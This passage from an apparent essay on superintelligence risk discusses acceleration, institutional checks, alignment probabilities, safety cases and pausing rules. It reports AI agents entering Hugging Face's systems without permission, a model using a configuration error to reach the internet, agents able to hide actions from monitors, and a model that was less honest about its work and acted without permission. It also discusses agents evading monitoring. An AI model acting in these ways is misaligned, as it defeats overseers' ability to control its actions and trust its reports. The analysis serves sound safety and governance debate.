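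Hardware could also slow the loop. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace.

Christiano's main evidence for acceleration comes from mathematics, where he says AI produced more progress in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning is similar enough to accelerate in the same way. He concedes that it is messier and more limited by computing power, but it also attracts much more money and attention. The concession matters because checking a formal proof takes little computing power, while testing an idea about training a large model may use thousands of chips for weeks.

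Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports another of his examples, a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that each take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%. This progress is rapid but doesn't prove acceleration, because steady improvement can produce such a jump when models reach the level the jobs demand.

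Over two months, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, though he warned that the data were weak. That roughly doubles the odds, so by his own account the new evidence is significant but far from decisive. He added that the METR researchers who worked inside Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion from its private data.

If research speeds up, safety work may not keep pace with capabilities research. Chen and colleagues warn that capabilities research gets quick feedback, while some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Their own agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. So despite the encouraging results on automated alignment research, the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone knows about their goals could grow.

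Gradual progress would not prove the optimists right either. The same systems would arrive later, and the extra years would help only if people used them to prepare. Christiano told his audience that there was no evidence of a slowdown within the next four years, and that another ten years of progress was reasonably likely.

### Whether greater intelligence would be enough to overpower people

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think arguments for catastrophe confuse intelligence with power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. People get this power mostly from technology rather than from unusually good brains, and they can use AI to strengthen their own defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, and to require a system to prove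 reliable in less important decisions before letting it make consequential ones. A highly intelligent system in a laboratory would therefore have little influence until people gave it some.

This is a good description of how a hospital or an electricity company adopts software, but it is less reassuring about systems that take access without permission. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers without anyone deciding that they had earned the right to. Competition could also weaken the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on because, as Christiano points out, refusing to use AI is risky when rival companies and countries are using it. A general who doubts an AI system's reliability might still put it in command if the enemy's system reacts in milliseconds.

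Grace also argues that even people with very bad intentions usually behave tolerably because doing otherwise is against their interests. Laws, wages and reputations might keep an imperfectly aligned AI in line too, although she thinks this works less well on more capable creatures. A burglar stays out of a house if he thinks its alarm works, but a superintelligence might know when such safeguards don't work.

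If many AI systems have many different goals, as she suggests, their rivalry might also stop any one of them from dominating. The Hugging Face incident weakens this hope somewhat, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to be separate ended up working together. But they all came from one company and were working on the same benchmark, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. Systems from competing companies might be less likely to do so.

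The number of AI systems matters as much as their intelligence. One brilliant person rarely becomes powerful alone, because power depends on money, allies and equipment. Christiano expects that, if progress since 2018 is a guide, there could be billions of AI systems within four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. These systems could ally with one another and earn money. The argument that intelligence is not power is persuasive for a single machine in a laboratory, but much less so for billions of them.

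### Whether leaders would respond well

A hopeful argument is that if AI gives visible warnings, leaders will take safety measures and those measures will be sufficient. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to limit the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole in it. Self-interest should also motivate politicians more than it has on climate change, because they and their families could die in an AI catastrophe they allowed.

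Institutions have also failed to prevent serious harm. Regulators did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008, and greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after scientists warned about them. The ozone case was unusually easy because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes could be developed. Only a few companies build the most capable AI too, but nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence, and the companies expect enormous profits from it.

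Past success could also mislead leaders. Rewards, penalties and the threat of being switched off may work well on AI systems as long as people can outthink those systems. A government could watch these methods work for ten years, conclude that the problem was under control, and cut funding for alternatives shortly before it needed them.

The response in 2026 has been mixed. The companies have an accord with the White House, but it is voluntary, and leaders who want to ignore the warnings can find a reason to do so. Infobae cites the news site Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

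Leaders who want to stop need to prepare in advance, and those who take the risk seriously only when a dangerous system is ready may be unable to pause safely. If a company delayed releasing a very powerful system for safety reasons, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it, and the delay would achieve little. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

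### Whether a future outside human control could be good

Some people think that losing control to a superintelligence need not be a disaster. They argue that nobody really controls the world now. Markets, rivalries and new technologies change it in ways that few people chose, and an individual has very little say in the result. A superintelligence that took charge and wanted what is best for people might do better.

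Aiming a superintelligent AI at a good outcome would require knowing what a good outcome is. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed aiming for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Nobody can write this down, because people do not know what options future technology will give them and so cannot know what they would choose.

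Grace thinks a superintelligence might not need to have exactly the right values. People already disagree about values, even after careful thought. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it shaped should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by other people. It is an open question how far outside that range an AI's values could be and still be acceptable.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a tiny fraction of the things an AI might want would be acceptable to humans. They ask the reader to consider a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but the stories would not make it likely, because the outcome is too specific to happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. They say the same of a future that is good for humans.

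The comparison works only if nobody is trying to bring about that future. Nobody is trying to create eight purple whales, but AI companies do try to train systems that treat people well. This disagreement therefore depends heavily on the earlier one about training. Developers can hope to achieve a good future if training gets close to the intended goals, but a good future would be a coincidence if training mostly produces systems that pursue high scores.

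Even a kind superintelligence would be open to a moral objection, since many people would rather make their own choices than have a wiser guardian make better ones. A practical objection is that people could no longer correct the system if its idea of a good life turned out to be mistaken.

### What evidence could settle in advance

Evidence from AI companies could do much to settle how fast AI will progress. The companies know how much of their research AI does, how much computing power each advance needs and whether the time between advances is shrinking. If they published this, outsiders could check whether automation is speeding research up more than its growing difficulty is slowing it down. Even if progress had been steady so far, it might not stay steady, but using this evidence would be much better than inferring the pace from mathematics.

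Researchers can also find out whether present failures are getting easier to fix by measuring whether each generation of models cheats less on hard tasks, whether a repair survives further training, and how quickly a company notices when its agents leave the systems they are supposed to stay in. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs last through extensive further training, so that is an obvious next experiment. Bad results would be strong evidence for the pessimists, because a method that fails on current models is unlikely to work on much more capable ones. Good results would be weaker evidence, because Cohen expects an agent to seize control only once it can confidently succeed, and nobody can safely put a superintelligence in that position to see what it does.

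Researchers can only partly test whether a superintelligent AI could overpower society. They can measure how well AI systems hack or persuade, and defenders can practise against those systems, but they cannot rehearse a contest with an opponent that invents strategies no one has thought of. How leaders would behave in a real emergency is similarly uncertain, since their response to a small incident reveals little about what they would do with a decisive military or commercial advantage at stake.

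More data would not settle whether people should accept a good future they do not control. Two people could agree about everything a superintelligence would do for humanity and still disagree about whether to put it in charge.

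## The argument for relying on institutions

Nobody can say in advance whether a superintelligence will be aligned, so a sensible plan has to allow for both possibilities. People can try to make alignment likely and also build institutions that would limit the damage if it failed. Political writers have applied the same reasoning to kings, parliaments and elected governments for nearly three centuries, and some of the objections to it are almost as old.

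### Planning for bad rulers

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume advised the designers of constitutions to suppose that every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest, and to arrange the government so that even a knave gains by serving the public. Hume argued that people who rely instead on the good will of their rulers have "no security at all".

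Hume thought the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave was true in politics but false in fact. He admitted that this seemed strange, and explained it by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a man acting alone, but a member of a party can count on its approval for anything that helps the party. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if most members act from self-interest, the honest ones can't change the result. Similarly, an AI company whose engineers are mostly scrupulous might still release a dangerous system because the people with the deciding votes are afraid of losing to a rival.

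Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume. Hamilton was one of three politicians who defended the proposed US Constitution in newspaper essays under the shared name Publius. In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, Publius wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Publius considered voters the main control on a government, but argued that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well. The chief precaution was to give the members of each branch of government the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. A senator who enjoys his powers will defend them against a president who tries to take them, whether or not the senator cares about liberty.

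The philosopher Karl Popper turned this into a general view of politics during the Second World War. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question. Everyone can agree that the best or wisest should rule, but that doesn't help when the ruler turns out to be neither. Popper instead asked how people can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He suspected that rulers had rarely been better or cleverer than average, but his argument required only that governments are not always good or wise.

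Popper's answer was that people must be able to remove their rulers. He called a government a democracy if the people can dismiss it without bloodshed, and a tyranny if they can get rid of it only by revolution. Decades later, in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) stressed that he had never claimed majorities are usually right. He considered voting a very imperfect procedure, but the best anyone had invented. He objected even to a benevolent dictator, because such a ruler takes away everybody else's responsibility.

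Much of the debate about AI still starts from Plato's question. People ask which company or country should build superintelligence first, or whose values it should have. Popper would ask what people could do if the winner, or the system itself, turned out to be bad. By his definition, a superintelligence that nobody could overrule or switch off would be a tyranny even if it governed well.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies institutional thinking to the internal design of AI systems. Chai compares present training methods to a city with no laws, where police officers must watch every encounter and correct each offence. Chai proposes building an AI system from modules that compete for computing resources under rules that make good behaviour each module's most advantageous choice. The proposal relies heavily on an analogy with economics, and a module that could gain by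 cheating would presumably do so. But Chai's stated aim is modest, since good design cannot guarantee alignment but can make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable. That aim suits laws and inspectors just as well.

### The argument in two probabilities

Let p be the chance that superintelligence turns out aligned, and let q be the chance that institutions catch and contain the failure if it does not. A good result can then come about in two ways. Either the system is aligned, which has probability p, or it is misaligned and institutions contain it, which has probability (1 − p)q. Adding the two gives:

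chance of a good result = p + (1 − p)q

If there are no effective institutions, q is zero and the chance of a good result is p. As q rises, that chance depends less on p.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

This is useful because nobody knows p, and Popper gave a reason to expect that to continue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that knowledge affects what happens in society, and that people cannot predict what they will know in future without already knowing it. Whether a superintelligence is aligned may well depend on research that nobody has done yet, so it is unwise to bet everything on one estimate of p. Estimates can still be useful, since people give sensible odds on many things they cannot predict.

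People who disagree about p can still agree on the proportion by which institutions would reduce the danger. Suppose that, without institutions, a pessimist puts the chance of disaster at 50% and an optimist puts it at 10%. If q is 0.5, institutions halve both figures, to 25% and 5%. The two may still disagree about how much to pay for institutions, because the pessimist expects them to lower the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points and the optimist by only five.

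Institutions might also raise p. A rule that delays a release until the developer has evidence of safety gives researchers more time, and a company that expects an inspection has reason to be careful. If p rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and q stayed at 0.5, the chance of a good result would rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

But institutions could also lower p, if developers took more risks because they trusted the inspectors to catch their mistakes. With q at 0.5, p would have to fall from 0.6 to below 0.2 before people were worse off than with no institutions. With q at only 0.1, a fall to about 0.55 would be enough, so a weak institution that everyone trusts could do more harm than good.

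The formula also leaves out what people might do with an aligned system, which may obey people with terrible intentions. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic problem is how much power superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever is using it. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if it served a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried in the 1980s and 1990s to develop or acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone. So even if p were 1, people would need institutions to control who can use a superintelligence and for what.

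### Risks that accumulate

The formula covers one system, but the world will probably face many. Suppose that companies build ten superintelligent systems, each with an independent 90% chance of being aligned. The chance that all ten are aligned is only about 35% (0.9^10). The chance of ten good results is about 60% if q is 0.5, and about 90% if q is 0.9.

The chances would not be fully independent, since systems trained by similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where one success guarantees the rest, the chance that all ten systems are aligned is still 90%. But new training methods and new companies would each add some risk.

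The philosopher Toby Ord described existential security in his book *The Precipice* with accumulated risk in mind. *What is existential security*, a post discussing passages from the book, quotes his definition of it as a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Reaching that state requires preserving humanity's potential by dealing with immediate dangers, and protecting it by creating lasting safeguards. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat.

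He does not ask for zero risk, which he thinks impossible, and he does not expect anyone to foresee every danger. That expectation would be unrealistic because the dangers change quickly. *The Precipice Revisited* describes changes over the roughly five years since Ord finished writing *The Precipice*.

Keeping existential risk low is not enough if the risk never falls. Ord calculates that a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny, since a risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

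The same arithmetic applies over a human lifetime. A 1% yearly risk of disaster compounds to about 39% over 50 years (1 − 0.99^50). If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, the accumulated risk is about 18%, and almost all of it comes in the first 50 years. If the halving starts a decade later, so that the yearly risk stays at 1% for 20 years, the total rises to about 26%.

Ord argues that keeping the risk falling need not take ever more work, because some efforts reduce risk in many periods at once. One of his examples is building institutions to investigate and manage risk. An inspectorate can examine each new AI system, whereas good luck with one system does little to protect anyone from the next.

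### Safeguards in layers

A high q does not require any single institution to be very reliable. Suppose a misaligned system has to get past three safeguards: tests before release, inspection by outsiders, and monitoring while it runs. Each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that one time in ten something defeats all three safeguards at once, such as the system being good enough at deception to fool every kind of examiner. The chance of total failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 11%. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce it only to about 10%, while halving the chance of the common cause to one in twenty would reduce it to about 6%. Once there are a few safeguards, making them different from one another matters more than adding to them. The UK AI Security Institute researchers who warned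 about automated alignment studies made a similar point about five studies that share one assumption.

The American founders worried about the same thing. Publius wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and not to depend on the other branches for their pay. Otherwise, the branches would be separate only in name. The legislature was the most powerful branch, so the Constitution divided it into two houses with different methods of election. The states and the federal government would also each control the other as well as themselves, providing a "double security".

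Publius allowed an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, so the method of choosing them had to put competence first. AI inspection has a worse version of this problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models learned what they know at the companies that build them and may go back to work there. They could have excellent judgment and still share the companies' blind spots.

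### Whether luck could be enough

Some people who take the risk seriously think the world could survive without strong institutions. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, because they learn human concepts from human writing and may need only a little further training to do what people mean. Companies also have commercial reasons to catch bad behavior. If aligned systems came first and greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, they could help solve the harder problem of aligning their successors, find and repair security holes, or demonstrate the danger in a way that convinced governments to act. People have handled other threats imperfectly and survived. They eradicated smallpox, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

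This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is certain, but it was easier to believe when AI companies trained their models mostly to predict human text. They now also train agents on the results of long tasks, which rewards whatever behaviour gets a high score.

The possibility of good luck is a reason to think that p is above zero, but it doesn't justify leaving q at zero. Someone who gives luck a 60% chance of being enough should still want protection in the other 40% of cases. The historical examples also owe a good deal to institutions. The World Health Organization coordinated the campaign against smallpox, and governments have used treaties, inspections and direct telephone lines to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Luck helped in the nuclear case too, but nobody can tell how much, which is worrying because the danger remains.

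Much of the optimistic story also depends on people responding well. A demonstration of danger is useful only if some government has the power to act on it, and aligned systems will search for security holes only if somebody tells them to. Optimists may assume that institutions will appear when people need them, but this is a much stronger assumption than it seems.

### Whether the argument only moves the problem

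Another objection is that a working institution is itself a favourable outcome, since its inspectors might be lazy or corrupt. A second inspectorate could watch the first, but it would need watching too, and so on without end.

Popper accepted that institutions depend partly on the people in them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he compared institutions to fortresses, which need both a good design and a good garrison, and he wrote that a politics of pure institutions was as impossible as a politics of pure personalities. He also denied that any method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof, since a majority can vote to destroy the institutions that protect it.

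The mathematician John von Neumann went further in a 1955 essay on surviving technology, which Nielsen quotes at length. He thought that any attempt to find automatically safe channels for technical progress would end in frustration. Only relative safety was possible, and it depended on a long series of small, correct decisions. If so, an institution needs continued attention after it is designed. But people make those decisions over many years, and most of them will not have been there at the start. An institution can give each of them the information and authority to decide well.

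Hume found a case in which the chain of guards seemed to run out. The British House of Commons controlled the supply of money and could have taken every other power in the state, so only the Commons itself could limit its power. Hume thought it had not taken those powers because the Crown had many offices to give away. Members who wanted one had a personal interest in preserving the Crown, and together with the honest members they formed a majority. He knew that his opponents called this corruption, but the arrangement worked without a further guard because the people in the most powerful body had their own reasons not to abuse its power.

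Fallible institutions can also check one another in a circle, with none at the top. A court can overrule an AI regulator, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can dismiss the legislature. This arrangement would fail if one participant became strong enough to overpower all the others, as a superintelligence might.

People can also test an institution in ways they cannot test a future superintelligence. A government could plant a known fault in an AI model and see whether its inspectors find it. If they miss it, the government can retrain or replace them. So although both plans depend on something going right, people can do more to improve the odds when they rely on institutions.

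The objection has more force if alignment and institutions tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In the careful world, p is 0.8 and institutions would contain 70% of failures. In the careless world, p is 0.4 and they would contain only 10%. The two containment rates average 40%, but q is lower because most failures happen in the careless world. Of every 100 cases, alignment fails in 10 careful ones and 30 careless ones. Institutions contain seven of the first group and three of the second, so q is 10/40, or 0.25. The formula should therefore use how well institutions work when alignment has already failed, which may be much worse than their ordinary record.

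### Errors that allow no second try

Institutions usually become good by making mistakes and correcting them. Popper wanted politics to share the critical spirit of natural science, in which people find and correct their errors, and he valued democratic institutions partly because they include methods for improving themselves. He described election day as a day of judgment, when voters decide whether to keep a government they have lived under. Voters can make that judgment only if they have survived the government's mistakes.

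A superintelligence might not leave anyone able to hold the next election. Suppose a new inspectorate catches half of all dangerous systems at first and would catch 90% after learning from ten failures. If the first failure is permanent, the inspectorate will never reach 90%, so its value depends only on how well it performs at first. This objection is serious because it applies to the feature of institutions that Popper admired, their ability to learn from mistakes.

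But relying on alignment has the same problem, since a developer who releases a misaligned superintelligence gets no second try. Institutions can at least learn from errors that are not permanent. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave investigators a case to study while the agents responsible were still far from superintelligent. Inspectors can rehearse, as hospitals and armies do, and copy methods that other industries developed after disasters. This learning works less well if the most dangerous systems behave differently from anything before them.

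Popper's definition of tyranny suggests a practical rule. People can tolerate a mistake they can still reverse, so the decisions that need the most caution are those that would remove the power to correct later mistakes. For example, releasing a model that its developer can withdraw is less dangerous than publishing one that anybody can copy, and letting an AI system advise a general is less dangerous than putting it in command with no way to countermand its orders. An institution that kept decisions reversible could be wrong about many other things and still have time to learn.

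### How large q has to be

If alignment has a 0.6 chance of succeeding (p), and institutions have a 0.02 chance of securing a good result when it fails (q), the overall chance of a good result is 0.608. Institutions that weak add less than one percentage point, and people would do better to put nearly all their effort into alignment research. The argument therefore holds only if q is not tiny.

Popper had a good reason to think that people could restrain even a very powerful human ruler. Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else alone, so even a tyrant depends on his secret police and hangmen, and must make concessions to keep them loyal. Popper said this would remain true as long as men remain human. A superintelligence might not need human helpers, because it could run copies of itself that never hesitate or change sides. Publius held that the means of defence must match the danger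 of attack, so evidence on whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves matters more to the argument than any historical precedent.

Institutions must also not ruin outcomes that would otherwise have been good. An authority with the power to stop dangerous AI everywhere could itself become a tyranny. If h is the chance that it spoils the result when the system is aligned, the formula becomes:

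chance of a good result = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)q

If q is 0.5 and h is 0.05, institutions raise the chance of a good result from 0.60 to 0.77 when p is 0.6, but only from 0.90 to 0.905 when p is 0.9. An optimist therefore has reason to insist on narrow powers and on a way to dismiss the people who hold them, even before counting the harm from delay.

q also depends on when institutions act. Before release, a system still runs on its developer's chips and electricity, and people can refuse to deploy it. Once it has spread to computers that nobody can find, people may have almost no power over it. Suppose institutions have a 40% chance of stopping a misaligned system before release and, if they fail, only a 2% chance of containing it afterwards. Then q is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.41, and nearly all of it comes from action before release.

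## Rules that stop development until safety is shown

One obvious rule that institutions could enforce before a system's release is to stop development until somebody shows that the next step is safe. Somebody first sets a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which stricter safeguards or a halt are required. Testers then measure whether a model has reached it. If it has, the developer must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. Somebody accepts or rejects the safety case, and work continues or stops accordingly.

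The leading AI companies have been writing rules like this for themselves since 2023. In 2026, OpenAI stopped work several times and classified a model in the most dangerous category under its own rules, while Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop. Between them, the companies have had problems with each of the five steps.

### Setting the threshold

Companies usually define a threshold by what a model could do or help somebody do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage from inside the company.

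A threshold has to be some way below the dangerous level, because models' abilities keep growing between tests. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it could more than triple between tests six months apart (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2), so a company testing that often would need to set its threshold at less than a third of the level it fears. Testing only before release is riskier still, because staff may have been using the model for months by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) or using it internally.

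Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and the recent proposals mostly leave it to others to decide. Amodei gives no values and would have a qualified government agency set them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises an OpenAI policy framework for specifying how federal law should override state law in far more detail than thresholds, methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models, although everything else in the framework depends on those.

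### Measuring ability when the tests run out

Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a hacking test, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). That rate would be enough for an attacker who can run the model thousands of times. The model might also do better with tools or instructions that the testers did not think of.

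Once models pass nearly all the hardest tests, testers can no longer use them to rule out dangerous capabilities. This happened to OpenAI in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first Critical model. It is sensible to treat a threshold as crossed when tests can no longer show otherwise, because the developer then bears the consequences of poor measurement.

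OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after the designation, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. This may have been a reasonable way to manage the risk of misuse, but restrictions on customers do little about agents that misbehave inside the company, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

### Perplexity as a common measure

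OpenAI has since proposed a threshold that does not depend on finding harder tests. The idea comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 22 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that really do come next. Perplexity measures how well this worked, using text that the developers kept out of training:

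log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

For example, if a model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next token 1/8, its log-perplexity on the two would be (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39. Its perplexity (lower is better) would be 4, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

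Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for several of OpenAI's models. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, the other two columns follow from them.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
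| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

The typical probability of the right token thus rises from 37% to 47% between fluent conversation and original mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which value, and he does not know which will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He therefore wants a limit on general ability, since a test for a particular danger is useful only if somebody has thought of that danger.

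Such small differences also make the limit hard to apply across companies. The published values measure how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own internal code, which its competitors cannot see. Another company's model would score differently on different text even if it were equally capable. Pachocki concedes this and expects that companies could find measures that work across their models if they agreed to be open.

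He also concedes that models have become much more capable by reasoning step by step before they answer, which does not lower their perplexity. This weakness matters more for a rule, because a company that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and keep improving its model through later training without changing the number the regulator watches. Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody knows where the floor is, and near it a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

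Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes Tenobrus of METR, who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to counting computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. That is a good argument for including perplexity in a rule, but a rule that used perplexity alone would be too easy to get around.

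### A limit on superintelligence relative to people

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the essay into a proposal for the whole industry. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI's unusual reason for the limits is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so success at alignment would not be enough to justify going further.

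The test for passing the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitors now rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before acting. Pachocki expects this method to work less well on more capable models, and suggests that developers should not cross the first threshold until they have invented a replacement.

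This is a more serious commitment than a promise to be careful, because people could see whether a company had kept it. But the proposal includes no number for the first threshold and no enforcer. OpenAI also says that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. If people working with AI tools count as more capable, each new model would help to justify a higher limit for the next one.

### What a safety case has to show

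Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to set out why they believe a design is safe. A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A developer might claim that a training run will not let an agent attack outside computers. The supporting claims could be that the agent cannot leave its sandbox (a closed environment), that a monitor would notice if it did, and that the monitor could stop the run in time. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately and send the argument back if, for instance, nobody has tested how quickly the run stops.

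OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks). OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which say developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep records that agents cannot alter, and use a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. Developers should also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block further progress if the model exceeds those limits. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model might then learn to cheat without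 writing down its plans.

These requirements are concrete, and an outside reviewer could check most of them. However, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how staff or customers use the finished model. They are also much better suited to showing that an agent is contained than that it is aligned, because whether a sandbox has a hole is a yes-or-no question, while good behaviour inside the sandbox is only indirect evidence about behaviour outside it.

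### The developer as its own judge

At present, the company that writes the safety case also decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is somewhat separate from the product teams, but it still depends largely on the company for information about the models.

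That information can be wrong even when everybody is honest. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A safety case that relied on the monitor would have contained a false claim, and the company's own reviewers might well have accepted it. Outsiders who work inside AI companies can catch some of these errors, but they cannot order a company to stop.

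### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has paused training more than once. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused the reinforcement learning of models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days.

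OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between machines and reached the live internet. The company fixed what they found, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also said that its agents had found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from its monitors. The pause was aimed at containment and improved it, but 11 days would not have been enough to find out whether the models were aligned.

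OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to what a stopping rule should do. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the planned release less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, at a time when Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's view, had a clear lead with its newest model.

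This decision was costly, although OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was not a clear test of whether a company would put safety ahead of sales. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Even a company that cared nothing about catastrophic risk would be reluctant to sell an assistant that lies about its work. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team distrusted.

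### Promises that weaken under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, used to include a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under this rule, a company two months ahead of its rivals might delay for about two months, and a company level with them might not delay at all. If several companies adopted the rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to stop.

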